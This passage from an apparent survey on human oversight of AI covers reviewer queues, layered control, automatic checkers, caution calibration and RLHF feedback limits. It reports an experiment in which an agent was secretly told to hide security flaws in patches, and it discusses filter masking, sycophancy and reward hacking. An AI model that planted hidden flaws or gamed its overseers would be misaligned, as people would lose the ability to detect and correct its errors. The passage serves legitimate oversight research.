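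*Flow-by-Flow* proposes to set the cap by scoring features that a program can count, without judging what the submissions say. A patent application with fifty claims and a 120-page description would use up more of the cap than one with three claims and ten pages. In the paper's simulations, this scheme postpones the overload by a median of three years compared with strengthening supervision alone. The simulations use assumed ranges for the growth rates, not measurements. In most simulations, the advantage disappears if the scheme's effect on the load fades within about six years.

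The overload never comes if capacity grows each year by at least the same percentage as the load. Better tools might keep capacity growing that fast for a while. Unlike a patent office, a company that runs its own AI agents can also limit its load, because it decides how many agents to start. If its reviewers can handle 12 cases an hour, it can stop adding agents when the agents produce about ten cases an hour.

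### Bunched arrivals and hurried reviewers

The formulas for the wait also assume that cases arrive independently of each other, but real cases often don't. *Flow-by-Flow* reports that the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times the November total, and that the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. If applications arrived independently at the November rate, the monthly total would normally vary by only a few hundred.

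Kingman's approximation, which Bartolucci and Vivo recommend for such cases, replaces the formula with

mean wait ≈ ρ/(1 − ρ) × (c_a² + c_s²)/2 × mean time per case

Here c_a² measures how irregular the arrivals are and c_s² measures how irregular the times per case are. Both are 1 in the standard model. For the reviewer at 90% utilisation, raising c_a² from 1 to 5 increases the wait from 45 minutes to 135. Bunched arrivals don't change the condition for a stable queue, so an office can meet this condition and still have long waits.

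Requests from AI agents can arrive in very large bunches, because many agents may run on the same model and instructions. Suppose a faulty update makes a hundred agents ask for help within a minute. If one reviewer spends five minutes on each request, the last agent gets an answer after eight hours and 20 minutes. If this happens once a month, the requests take up only about 5% of the reviewer's working time, so monthly averages will not show the problem. Operators could avoid some of the delay by updating a few agents at a time.

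The other doubtful assumption is that reviewers work in the same way however long the queue is. Bartolucci and Vivo argue that a sensible reviewer would not. An hour spent checking one draft delays every case behind it, so the reviewer should check a draft only if its chance of containing an error exceeds

θ / (κ × K)

where θ is the cost of that delay per hour of review, κ is how quickly review finds errors and K is the loss from an error that gets through. As the queue gets longer, θ rises, and the reviewer lets riskier drafts through. In one of their calculated examples, risky drafts become more common and the threshold rises from 11% to 33%. A draft with a one-in-four chance of an error would have received a check before and receives none now.

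That model describes what a rational reviewer would do and uses no data from real reviewers. But *Flow-by-Flow* cites evidence from patent examination that is consistent with it. Examiners get fewer hours per application after a promotion. They then search less, grant more patents and grant weaker ones on average.

Hurrying also greatly shortens a queue. If the reviewer with 10.8 arrivals an hour spends four minutes per case instead of five, the mean time in the system falls from 50 minutes to 14. Anyone who monitors only waiting times will see a large improvement. To measure how many more errors got through, they would have to plant errors in both busy and quiet hours.

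## Can faster automatic layers make up for a slow overseer?

People can leave urgent corrections to a machine instead of hurrying through a long queue. The tank operator does this until the automatic controller sticks.

People don't have to act at machine speed if they set the goals and limits for a fast automatic layer that handles quick disturbances. This is the main reply to the pessimistic calculations about delay and information rate. The reply holds for many machines, but it depends on how much warning the person gets and what happens when the fast layer makes a mistake.

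### Bumps and bends

A mountain biker has to deal with bumps, which arrive without warning, and with bends, which are visible in advance. Nakahira, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Diversity-enabled sweet spots in layered architectures and speed-accuracy trade-offs in sensorimotor control*, describe both with one equation:

x(next) = x + w + u

Here x is the distance from the middle of the trail, w is the push from a bump or bend, and u is the rider's correction. The corrections carry R bits per step and take effect T steps after the disturbance. If no push is larger than 1 unit, the smallest error that any controller can guarantee is

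max(0, T) + 1/(2^R − 1)

The first term comes from delay and the second from coarse corrections. With T = 3 and R = 2, the limit is 3.33 units. Unlimited precision would remove only the 0.33, while cutting the delay by one step would remove a whole unit. T is the delay minus the warning, so the first term disappears if the rider sees a bend early enough.

Nerves can't easily be both fast and precise. A nerve is a bundle of fibres called axons, and thick axons carry signals faster, but fewer of them fit into the same space. Nakahira and colleagues approximate this trade-off as R = λ × (signalling delay), where R is the information rate and λ depends on the space and energy available. Halving the delay halves the information rate. The nerve that carries signals about head movement has about 20,000 thick axons, and the eyes respond to it in about 10 milliseconds. The optic nerve has about a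 million much thinner axons, and the visual loop takes about 100 milliseconds. A hand moving from side to side starts to blur at one or two cycles per second, but if the hand stays still and the head shakes instead, the blurring starts only above 20 cycles per second.

The combination of a fast, coarse layer for bumps and a slow, precise layer for bends can do better than two identical layers. Suppose λ is 1, bumps and bends both push by up to 1 unit, and the rider sees each bend five steps ahead:

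| Layer for bumps | Layer for bends | Guaranteed error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step, 1 bit | 1 step, 1 bit | 3.00 |
| 2 steps, 2 bits | 2 steps, 2 bits | 2.67 |
| 5 steps, 5 bits | 5 steps, 5 bits | 5.06 |
| 1 step, 1 bit | 5 steps, 5 bits | 2.03 |

The mixed design works best because the slow layer's delay does no harm as long as the warning comes at least that far ahead. People also mix speeds within a single movement. In *Fitts' Law for speed-accuracy trade-off describes a diversity-enabled sweet spot*, Nakahira, Liu and colleagues (2019) had people move a cursor to a target with a steering wheel. They generally reached the target sooner when they could use both a fast and a slow speed than when they had only one, and they typically started fast and slowed down near the target.

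For an overseer, the important part of the model is the advance warning. If a person needs ten minutes to respond but sees a change coming only four minutes ahead, the response comes six minutes late. Adding a faster automatic layer to handle the bumps doesn't shorten that delay.

### Four people on a simulated trail

Nakahira and colleagues tested the model on four people, who turned a gaming wheel to follow a winding trail on a screen. In one condition, a motor pushed the wheel for half a second at a time to imitate bumps. In another, the trail turned left and right at random moments. The third condition had both bumps and turns. If separate layers handle the bumps and the turns, the error in the third condition should equal the sum of the errors in the first two. The measured error and this sum had a correlation of 0.57 and did not differ significantly.

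This support is moderate because a correlation of 0.57 accounts for about a third of the variation, and a test with four people can easily miss a real difference.

In a second experiment, the software changed the delay, the precision or both. The delay ranged from −0.8 to 0.4 seconds (a negative delay let people see the trail in advance), and the precision ranged from 1 to 7 bits. Each setting lasted 30 seconds, and only the last 20 counted. The error from delay and low precision together was about the sum of their separate errors, after allowing for the error people make without either.

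Both layers in these experiments were inside one person, whose reflexes and planning had worked together since childhood. The bumps also didn't shake the screen. On a real trail, bumps make the bends harder to see, so Nakahira and colleagues expect that the errors there might no longer simply add up. An automatic layer that floods its overseer with alerts could have a similar effect.

### Layers in machines

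*Towards a Theory of Control Architecture* (Matni, Ames and Doyle, 2024) describes the same arrangement in aircraft, robots and power grids. Its general design has three layers that run at different rates. The slowest chooses goals, the next plans a path to them, and the fastest keeps the machine on that path.

They also extend the error bound to systems in which the error multiplies by a at every step. The data-rate theorem still applies, so a must be smaller than 2^R. For a positive delay T, the smallest error anyone can guarantee is

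1 + a + … + a^(T−1) + a^T / (2^R − a)

With enough warning, the limit is 1/(2^R − a). If the error doubles at each step (a = 2) and the controller gets 2 bits per step (R = 2), the limit is 0.5 with enough warning, 2 with a delay of one step and 47 with a delay of five. A slow person should therefore not have to stabilise such a system. If the fast layer stops errors from growing, the person oversees a stable system, for which the data-rate theorem sets no minimum rate.

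A fast layer can also enforce limits that people set beforehand. Matni and colleagues describe a truck whose cruise control has a safety filter, which replaces each command with the nearest one that keeps a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. The distance in metres has to be at least half the speed in kilometres per hour, so a truck at 80 km/h has to stay at least 40 metres back. On a full-size truck without a trailer, the cruise control alone caused a collision, but with the filter the truck kept its distance. The filter uses a simple model in which the vehicle ahead drives at a constant speed, and the engineers added a margin for differences between the model and the real truck.

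This works because speed and distance are easy to measure and the rule is a short formula, whereas nobody has a similar formula for detecting a misleading legal summary.

Sometimes the fast layer can slow the growth of errors but not stop it, and a person has to step in now and then. Pang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Wireless Human-Machine Collaboration in Industry 5.0*, derive a condition for such systems when the machine acts at every step and the person only occasionally. Let V be a measure of the error. It grows by a factor of at most α_M in a step when only the machine acts, and changes by a factor of at most α_HM when the person acts too. If no messages get lost, the system is stable if

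E[α_M^L] × α_HM < 1

where E is the average and L is the number of steps between human commands. In their numerical examples, V grows by 1% per step under the machine alone and by 2% if nobody acts. A person who steps in every 50 steps must then remove more than 39% of V each time, compared with 63% without the machine's help. At one intervention every 200 steps, the figure with the machine's help rises to 86%.

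Irregular interventions make the overseer's job harder. If V grows by 5% per step, a person who acts every 50 steps has to remove more than 91% of it each time. If half the gaps last 20 steps and half last 80, the average gap is still 50, but the share to remove rises to 96%, because the extra growth in the long gaps exceeds the growth avoided in the short ones. A system that fails the condition may still be stable. The condition is mainly about how late people act, and Pang and colleagues don't model how fatigue or workload might make the commands themselves worse.

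### Fast checkers for AI agents

The fast layer around an AI agent is often another AI model, which checks the agent's output before a person sees it. *Minimal Oversight*, whose model of delegated tasks appeared earlier, calls such an arrangement a "governed delegation channel". A reviewer, human or automatic, checks a share B of the tasks. The error rate is ε₀ for unchecked tasks and ε₁ for checked ones. If whoever uses the results (the "decoder") knows which tasks the reviewer checked, the capacity in bits per task is

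(1 − B) × [1 − H(ε₀)] + B × [1 − H(ε₁)]

Here H(ε) is the entropy of an event with probability ε. If the decoder doesn't know, the capacity depends only on the average error rate:

1 − H((1 − B) × ε₀ + B × ε₁)

In one of the paper's examples, the agent is right 80% of the time and the reviewer catches 70% of its errors, so the error rate is 20% without review (ε₀) and 6% with it (ε₁). If the reviewer checks half the tasks, 13% of answers are wrong on average. The capacity is then 0.475 bits per task with a record of the checks and 0.443 without one. The record doesn't correct any answers, but the user can see from it which ones deserve more trust. The capacity would be 0.278 with no review and 0.673 with every task reviewed.

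The same formulas show why a mediocre automatic checker can beat a good human one. Suppose a person has time to check only 10% of this agent's tasks but catches 90% of the errors in them, while a program checks everything and catches half:

| Who checks | Wrong answers | Capacity with a record |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20% | 0.278 bits |
| Person, 10% of tasks | 18.2% | 0.336 bits |
| Program, all tasks | 10% | 0.531 bits |
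| Program, then person on 10% | 9.1% | 0.570 bits |

The last row assumes that the person is as good at catching the errors the program missed as at catching errors in general. The person may well be worse at catching them, because the program will tend to remove the obvious errors first.

### Setting the level of caution from late reports

The people who run a fast layer must also decide how cautious it should be. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) proposes a rule that sets the level of caution automatically and still works when reports of harm arrive late.

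In their scheme, an agent proposes several actions and scores the usefulness U of each. One of the options is always a cautious default, such as doing nothing. A panel of overseers, which may be weaker AI models, also scores every action. The penalty Δ is the sum of the differences between each overseer's score for the action and for the default. The system then takes the action with the highest value of U − λ × Δ, where λ is the level of caution. After each action, it receives a report of the loss, from 0 for no harm to 1, and updates

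λ(next) = λ + η × (loss − α)

where α is the loss rate that people are willing to tolerate and η sets the size of the adjustments. With α at 5%, it takes 19 harmless actions to undo the extra caution from one harmful one.

Suppose each loss becomes known at most D actions later. Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss over the first n actions is then at most

α + [(λ̄ − λ₀)/η + D + 1] / n

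where λ₀ is the starting level of caution and λ̄ is a level at which the system always chooses the default. If (λ̄ − λ₀)/η is 10 and α is 5%, the bound after 1,000 actions is 6.1% without delay and 56% with a delay of 500 actions. After 100,000 actions with that delay, it is 5.5%. The delay can add up to 500 harmful actions to the total that the bound allows, but it doesn't change the long-run rate.

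Delay does less damage here than in the tank, because the default is always safe. The level of caution may still swing too far in either direction, but the harm stops once caution is high enough. The proof therefore assumes that the default is available in every situation and never causes a loss. For every other action, at least one overseer must score it differently from the default, or no amount of caution would rule it out. Every loss must also become known within the delay. Random errors in the reports add only a term that shrinks over time, but consistent errors can keep the true loss rate above its target. If reviewers always overlook half of the losses, the true rate can settle at 10% when the target is 5%.

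Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 programming tasks. For each task, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches with different amounts of effort. Half the time, it received secret instructions to hide a security flaw in the most thorough patch. The least thorough patch was the default and never contained a planted flaw. Ten runs of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the patches after seeing four random files from the project.

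| Rule | Chosen patches with a planted flaw | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the most thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method stayed close to its targets, but at the 5% target it gave up most of the benefit of the thorough patches. The experimenters also knew immediately which patches contained a planted flaw, whereas a company might find out months later or never. The guarantee doesn't cover unreported losses, so if people have to find the losses, the fast layer still depends on how many they can find. Overman and Bayati add that their method controls a long-run rate and is less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes.

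### What the filter hides

Many fast layers also control which cases a person sees. Suppose a filter is as accurate as the earlier overseer who, among 100,000 actions, flagged 90 of the 100 bad ones and 4,995 good ones. A person behind this filter has only 5,085 cases to review, but even a perfect reviewer can catch only 90 of the 100 bad actions, because the filter doesn't pass on the other ten. An amplification factor like the one in *The CASE Framework* would put this person's capacity at about twenty times its unaided level, even though they can't catch any of those ten.

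This follows from the data-processing inequality. *Minimal Oversight* proves a version for chains of agents and checkers, showing that a chain's capacity can't exceed that of its weakest stage. A later stage can do better only with information from another source, as when a reviewer reruns the program's tests.

Layers also help less if they fail on the same cases. Suppose a filter and a person each examine every action and each misses 10% of the bad ones. If their mistakes are independent, 1% of bad actions get past both. With a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, 5.5% do, and with a correlation of 1 the second layer adds nothing. A checker built on the same model as the agent might share the misunderstanding that caused the error. In one of the simulations in *Minimal Oversight*, two branches of a workflow relied on the same source. Their shared errors hardly changed the average quality,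 so someone who watched only the average would not have expected the 29% drop in quality when the source failed. The simulation uses the paper's own assumptions, so it doesn't measure how strongly the errors of real checkers correlate.

A good filter can also make it harder to notice that the agent is getting worse, a problem the paper calls masking. If the agent is right 80% of the time and the filter corrects 70% of its errors, 94% of the delivered answers are right. If the agent's accuracy falls to 60%, the accuracy of the delivered answers falls only to 88%. The paper recommends recording results before and after correction so the overseer can see both.

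Someone must also watch for decline in the system as a whole, including the filter. *Minimal Oversight* estimates how long a system can run before a person has to intervene by dividing its spare quality by the rate at which quality declines. In a partly reconstructed software workflow, the best achievable quality is 0.86 and the target is 0.75. Subtracting 0.046 for the workflow's complexity leaves 0.064 to spare. If quality declines by 0.012 per time unit, a person has to intervene after about 5.3 units. In the paper's simulations, the formula overestimated the time by about 20%. It also assumes a steady decline, so it gives no warning of a new kind of attack that suddenly defeats the filter.

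### When does the human limit stop binding?

The fast layer must keep the system within acceptable limits for longer than the person takes to respond, including the time to notice a problem and any wait in a queue. The tank's controller can do this when it works. An automatic checker can't do this for a type of fault it never detects, however fast it is.

The decisions left to the person must also change slowly or be predictable. Matni and colleagues note that the biker's two layers would fail if the planned path had to change faster than vision could follow. An overseer who sets an agent's spending limit once a week doesn't face this problem, but one who has to write a new rule whenever the agent meets an unfamiliar situation may, because a faster agent meets those situations more often.

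The fast layer can also fail, leaving the person to control the system with the same delay as before. The tank's operator had 49 minutes after the controller stuck. If the error had doubled every second instead of every ten minutes, the operator would have had less than five seconds. A system that fast needs a separate automatic shutdown that doesn't rely on the first controller or its sensors.

Finally, someone has to measure how often the filter misses bad cases by checking a random sample of the cases it let through. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 of those cases is bad, a reviewer who makes no mistakes has to examine about 3,000 and find nothing wrong. At five minutes each, that takes 250 hours, and the reviewer has to start again whenever a developer replaces the filter or the agent.

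## What limits apply when people teach a system by feedback?

People can also shape a system in advance, so that it makes fewer mistakes for an overseer or a filter to catch. They rate, compare or correct its outputs, and a developer trains the system on the results. This approach is limited by how much the system can learn about what people want. The limits on delay and growth don't apply, because a rating that arrives a week late holds up the training but doesn't make anything unstable.

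The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) lists four common kinds of feedback: labels, rewards, demonstrations and comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people typically pick the better of two answers from a language model, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. The developers then adjust the language model so that the reward model gives its answers high scores.

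### Ten answers for 1,024 targets

A developer wants an assistant to write in a particular style. The style depends on ten two-way choices, such as formal or informal and brief or detailed, so there are 1,024 possible styles. If all of them are equally likely, identifying the right one takes log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. A yes-or-no answer carries at most 1 bit, so the assistant needs at least ten answers. Ten are enough if each question covers a different choice and the developer never makes a mistake.

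If one answer in ten is wrong, each answer carries only 0.531 bits, and reliably identifying ten preferences takes at least about 19 answers. Simple repetition takes more. Asking each question three times and going with the majority uses 30 answers and gets all ten preferences right only 75% of the time, while asking five times uses 50 answers and succeeds 92% of the time.

Badly chosen questions increase the number of answers needed just as much. If 99% of the targets would lead to the same answer to a question, asking it yields only 0.081 bits on average. At that rate, the system would need at least 124 answers, even from a developer who never makes a mistake.

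### From a person's aim to a recorded answer

*The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) treats the person who gives feedback as a channel with two stages. What the person really wants, the target U, leads to an internal judgement H, which leads to the recorded feedback Y. The system also sees the context S, such as the question it had to answer. Cognitive capacity is the most information that the judgement can contain about the target, and articulation capacity is the most that the feedback can contain about the judgement. By the data-processing inequality, the feedback can't contain more information about the target than the smaller of these two capacities.

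For example, a rater who can tell 64 kinds of answer apart has a cognitive capacity of up to 6 bits, but a form that offers only "good" and "bad" limits the total to 1 bit. Cao regards cognition as the typical bottleneck, but with only two options, the form is more likely to be the bottleneck.

Cao's lower bound comes from Fano's inequality, a standard result about guessing. If M targets are equally likely and the feedback carries C bits about the right one, log₂ M − C bits of uncertainty remain. Now let the system guess, and let someone tell it whether the guess was right, which is worth at most 1 bit. After a right guess no uncertainty remains, and after a wrong one at most log₂ M bits do. If P is the probability of a wrong guess, the uncertainty before the guess was therefore at most 1 + P × log₂ M, which gives

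P ≥ 1 − (C + 1) / log₂ M

Cao multiplies the right side by the smallest loss that a wrong guess can cause, so that the bound also covers mistakes with minor consequences. If every mistake counts fully, the smallest possible error rates are:

| Capacity of the feedback | 1,024 targets | 1,048,576 targets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 80% | 90% |
| 5 bits | 40% | 70% |
| 8 bits | 10% | 55% |
| 17 bits | no limit | 10% |

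Feedback must carry at least 8 bits to get the error down to 10% with 1,024 targets, and at least 17 bits with about a million. The required capacity grows with the logarithm of the number of targets. Each additional yes-or-no preference doubles the number of targets, so the required capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of preferences. Cao concludes that a system meant to serve many groups with different values needs correspondingly better feedback.

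The real error rate can be much higher than the bound. Five noiseless yes-or-no answers leave 32 of the 1,024 targets, so a system that guessed among them would be wrong 97% of the time, while the bound is 40%. But no bound that depends only on capacity could be much higher. A rater who named the right target 60% of the time, and otherwise a random wrong one, would also convey about 5 bits, and a system that used the rater's answers would be wrong 40% of the time.

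### Do more labels lower the floor?

The bound doesn't depend on the number of training examples, so Cao concludes that more labels alone can't bring the error below it. This holds for the setup in Cao's proof, where each example has its own target and the system gets one piece of feedback about it. For example, if a million customers each want one of 1,024 things and each clicks once, the error is at least 80%, and adding another million customers doesn't lower that minimum.

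In RLHF, people often give many answers about the same aim, as with the developer who has ten preferences. Together these answers form one long message, whose capacity can grow with each answer. The bound falls to zero after nine noiseless answers, and the system knows the target after ten good ones. The claim about labels therefore doesn't apply to a fixed aim that people can answer many questions about.

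Collecting more answers can make up for a form that records too little, but not for information the raters never had. Suppose the developer hires raters whose briefing covers only six of the ten preferences. Their answers can never contain more than 6 bits about the target, so even after a million answers, 16 targets are still equally likely.

Fano's inequality is proven, but applying it to human feedback requires an assumption about the rater's capacity. Cao doesn't measure this capacity and lists measuring it as a priority for future work. *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues, 2022) surveys models that treat decision-makers as channels with a limited rate, but these models don't give a particular rater's capacity. Measured rates for typing or pressing keys don't give it either, because they describe how fast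 a person passes on a signal, not how well a judgement reflects what somebody wants.

### Learning the raters' mistakes

Cao pairs the lower bound with an upper bound from a branch of learning theory called PAC-Bayes. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average loss on new cases is at most

training loss + √((KL + ln(1/δ)) / (2m))

where m is the number of examples and KL measures, in nats, how far training has moved the system from a starting point fixed before anyone saw the data. With 20,000 examples, a KL of 100 and δ at 5%, the loss on new cases is at most 5.1 percentage points above the training loss.

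Cao shows that the average KL is at most m × C plus some other terms, so the same capacity appears in both bounds. But using this limit in place of the actual KL makes the upper bound very loose. If KL were as large as m × C, the m would cancel and the square root in the upper bound would be at least √(C/2), with C in nats. That is 59 percentage points for a capacity of 1 bit. Above 2.9 bits it exceeds 100 points, which makes the bound useless to a developer. A useful guarantee would need the actual KL, which may be much smaller.

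The two bounds also apply to the same error only under special conditions. One condition is that the developer scores the system by its expected true loss given the feedback. To calculate that score, the developer must know how likely each target is after each piece of feedback, and a developer who knew this would already have solved much of the problem.

The more useful part of the argument is what Cao calls "overfitting to the channel". If a thousand yes-or-no answers cover a thousand separate facts, and one answer in ten is wrong at random, the answers contain 531 bits about the facts and 469 bits about which answers are wrong. A system trained until it reproduces all thousand answers has learned both. If the mistakes follow a pattern, for example because raters prefer longer answers, the system can learn the pattern and apply it to new questions. Cao suggests that this contributes to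 sycophancy, where a system tells people what they want to hear, and to reward hacking, where it exploits flaws in its score. This is plausible, but Cao doesn't test it.

### Three sources of error

Rodriguez Dominguez (2026), in *Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck*, divides the errors in human feedback into three types. Annotation noise is random mistakes. Preference distortion is consistent bias unrelated to quality. Semantic compression is the loss of detail when a judgement has to fit into words or fixed categories.

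For example, suppose an answer deserves 6.4 out of 10. The form accepts only whole numbers, so a perfect rater would enter 6. Real raters add a point for a confident tone, which makes 7, and some enter 6 or 8 by mistake. Averaging a thousand ratings cancels out these mistakes, but the result is still close to 7 because averaging doesn't remove the rounding or the extra point.

Rodriguez Dominguez counts all three as parts of an error floor that remains however much data the system gets. This is too pessimistic about noise. A system trained to minimise squared error learns the average rating, so noise that averages to zero only increases the number of ratings it needs. The other two sources can leave a permanent error.

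The main theorem has three assumptions: everything the system learns about the true target comes through human feedback, training finds a system that does as well as possible by the human standard, and every such system falls short of the best possible one by at least some positive amount γ. It follows that the trained system eventually falls short by at least γ. The proof is valid, but the third assumption already includes this minimum shortfall. Whether γ is positive for a given group of raters is an empirical question.

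The paper then derives similar floors in six mathematical frameworks. One of these results, about RLHF, is wrong as stated. According to this result, if raters' bias varies between policies (ways of answering), the policy they like best must be worse than the truly best one. But suppose two policies are worth 1 and 0, and raters overvalue the better one at 1.5. Their bias varies, yet they still choose the better policy, because bias does harm only if it changes which policy ranks highest.

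If two different states of the world lead to exactly the same feedback, a system can't learn to tell them apart from that feedback, however much it gets. Suppose raters can't see a certain security flaw, and 30% of programs have it. A system that learns about the flaw only from their ratings will misjudge whether a program is safe at least 30% of the time.

### Do the experiments show a floor?

In the first experiment, Rodriguez Dominguez trained three small reward models on 1,000 pairs of answers from a public set of human preferences and tested them on 300 other pairs. The second signal was how probable a small language model, TinyLlama, considered each answer. The share of test pairs that each method ranked as people had was:

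| Reward model | Human feedback only | Best mix with the second signal |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 39.9% | 45.8% |
| DistilRoBERTa | 43.3% | 44.0% |
| RoBERTa-base | 44.1% | 46.5% |

Rodriguez Dominguez takes the gains from mixing as support for the theory. But random guessing would score 50%, so every method in the table did worse than chance. When the experimenter reversed 40% of the training labels, BERT-tiny's accuracy with human feedback alone fell only from 39.9% to 38.9%, which suggests that it had learned little from the labels. The test also measures agreement with people, so it can't show how far people's preferences are from some truer standard.

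RoBERTa-base trained on human feedback alone improved from 34.9% to 45.7% as the number of training pairs rose from 2,000 to 16,000, and it was still improving at the end. At 8,000 pairs, the mix did slightly worse than human feedback alone for all three models. These figures don't show an error floor.

A second experiment used made-up data with a known target. As the weight on simulated human feedback rose from 0 to 1, the measured error in the learned target rose from 0.33 to 5.20. The accuracy of the choices stayed close to chance, falling only from 51.0% to 49.3%.

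The third experiment used GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Each pair contained one correct and one incorrect solution written by a language model, and the second signal was whether the solution's final answer matched the answer key. Human feedback alone picked the correct solution 69.6% of the time. Accuracy rose to 86.8% with a quarter of the weight on the answer key, 98.3% with half, and 100% with three-quarters. The answer key also decided which solution counted as correct, so the 100% result was built into the experiment's design.

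In the last experiment, which used HumanEval programming problems, the "human" signal was a learned model of style, and the second signal was whether a program passed its tests. The style model picked the working program 48.1% of the time, while the test results alone were right 100% of the time. An equal mix of the two also scored 48.1%. Rodriguez Dominguez attributes this to rescaling the scores before averaging, which cancelled the effect of the test results. So a system can have all the information it needs and still lose it when combining its sources.

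### What an outside signal adds

The general result about auxiliary signals doesn't depend on these experiments. The information from two sources together is

I(Y\*; human) + I(Y\*; auxiliary | human)

where Y\* is the true target and the second term counts only what the auxiliary signal adds to the human feedback. If that term is positive, the total goes up and the floor can fall. If the two sources together determine the target, the floor disappears. In the example with 1,024 targets, a program that rules out all but 64 of them supplies 4 bits, and people have to supply only the other 6.

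Running a program can reveal the security flaw that the raters couldn't see, if a test triggers it. But a program can pass every test and still not do what the customer wanted. An auxiliary signal, such as a test result, removes only the errors it gives information about, so it works best in mathematics and programming, where people can write down much of what counts as correct. The judgments of a model trained on the same ratings add no new information about the target, although they may reduce some noise.

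### Better questions

In the offline form of RLHF, developers collect all the comparisons before they train the language model. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) points out that this wastes expensive feedback, because the system can't explore new kinds of answer as it learns. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, updated a model after every 64 comparisons and used an estimate of its uncertainty to choose which answers to compare next. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the model did as well as one trained by offline RLHF on 200,000, though part of the gain came from other changes to the training method. They extrapolate that a million comparisons could match a billion.

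A larger reward model made the choices in place of people and also scored the results. The experiment therefore shows that a system can learn a rater's preferences much faster, but it can't show whether better questions correct a rater's mistakes.

A single well-chosen question can remove some error floors. *NL-PAC* (Anahtarci, 2026) gives the example of an instruction to label comments as toxic or safe that doesn't mention sarcasm. One reading counts "That was a brilliant move, genius" as toxic, and the other counts only literal insults. Suppose the two readings disagree on 20% of comments. However the system labels those comments, its error rates under the two readings add up to at least 20%, so it is wrong at least 10% of the time under one of them. More labels don't lower this floor if they don't reveal which reading the developer meant, but the developer can remove it by saying whether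 sarcasm counts.

Anahtarci analyzes language models that label data in place of people. In a test with a small Qwen model, the guaranteed floor was positive for one wording of an instruction and zero for a paraphrase. This result does not show whether people would find the first wording ambiguous.

Other limits come from whom the developer asks. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) studies users who want different things and make one comparison each. In its model, people choose more reliably when they care more about the difference between the answers. Suppose 40% of users value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0, while the other 60% value A at 0 and B at 0.4. A has the higher average value, 0.40 to 0.24. But if the first group picks A 99.3% of the time, the model implies that B wins 53% of all comparisons. The result would look the same if every user slightly preferred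 B, so the developer couldn't tell the two populations apart even if a billion users each compared A and B once.

Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this loss in every population when each user answers only once. At the level of reliability in the example, the best option can be worth about 2.5 times as much to the average user as the one the method picks. If each user makes several comparisons, the same limit applies to RLHF and to many other methods, roughly those that avoid any option that loses head-to-head against every other. In the example, RLHF would favour B however many comparisons each user made. A method that estimated how strongly each user feels could choose A, but it would need many repeated comparisons from the same user, and the user would have to decide afresh each time, because repeating the first answer adds no information.

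### What the system already knows

Twenty thousand choices carry at most 20,000 bits, or 2,500 bytes, about as much as a page of plain text. That is far too little to teach a model English or arithmetic. The model that Asghari and colleagues trained had already learned skills like these, mostly from pretraining on large amounts of text, so the feedback only had to select among things it could already do.

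Prior knowledge of this kind reduces how many bits people have to supply. If pretraining makes one of the 1,024 styles 50% likely and the rest equally likely, the uncertainty falls from 10 bits to 6. If it makes one style 90% likely, only about 1.5 bits remain. Cao's lower bound leaves this out, because it assumes that all M targets are equally likely whatever the context. A realistic figure would count only the targets that are still plausible after pretraining. *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, similarly suggests that it would help if most of alignment could happen during pretraining, because alignment takes a lot of work when there are many values to convey.

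The prior reduces the feedback needed only if it is roughly right. If pretraining has given the true target a probability of one in a million, the feedback has to supply about 20 bits of evidence for it instead of 10. If the system gives the target zero probability, no amount of feedback can raise it.

Pretraining text also comes mostly from people, and Rodriguez Dominguez counts it as part of the human channel. It can fill in what a group of raters didn't know, such as the four preferences missing from their briefing, if other people wrote about them, but it can't correct a mistake that nearly everyone makes. If most writers and most raters wrongly believe that a certain medicine works, the raters' comparisons will reinforce what the model learned from the text, and correcting the mistake would take outside evidence, such as a clinical trial.

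## What happens when people supervise AI agents at work?

Most of the measurements so far come from laboratories, and most of the reviewers in the worked examples were hypothetical. In 2025 and 2026, companies and researchers began to publish records of people supervising AI agents in their ordinary jobs. Nearly all the records cover programming, where software logs each change and review. They show how long agents run and how often people step in, but rarely whether those people were right.

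### How long agents run alone

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions between people and agents in late 2025 and early 2026. Many of them involved Claude Code, a coding agent that Anthropic sells, so the company is reporting on its own product. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the sessions, so Anthropic's language model, Claude, classified them.

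A turn lasts from when Claude Code starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn took about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat.

How many agents a typical user can run at once depends mostly on how long the user takes to read each result and reply. If that takes 15 seconds, turns of 45 seconds give a fan-out of 4. If it takes a minute, the fan-out is 1.75, which doesn't leave enough time for a second agent. A 45-minute turn followed by a five-minute review gives a fan-out of 10. These figures are probably too high, because a turn can go wrong long before it ends.

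### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can let it approve everything automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions used it in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

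Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise, but have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Information theory supports part of this argument. A user who approves every step conveys zero bits, so automating the approvals loses no information. The choice of which turns to interrupt can convey up to 0.29 bits per turn if the user interrupts 5% of turns, and up to 0.44 bits at 9%. Whatever the user types next adds more.

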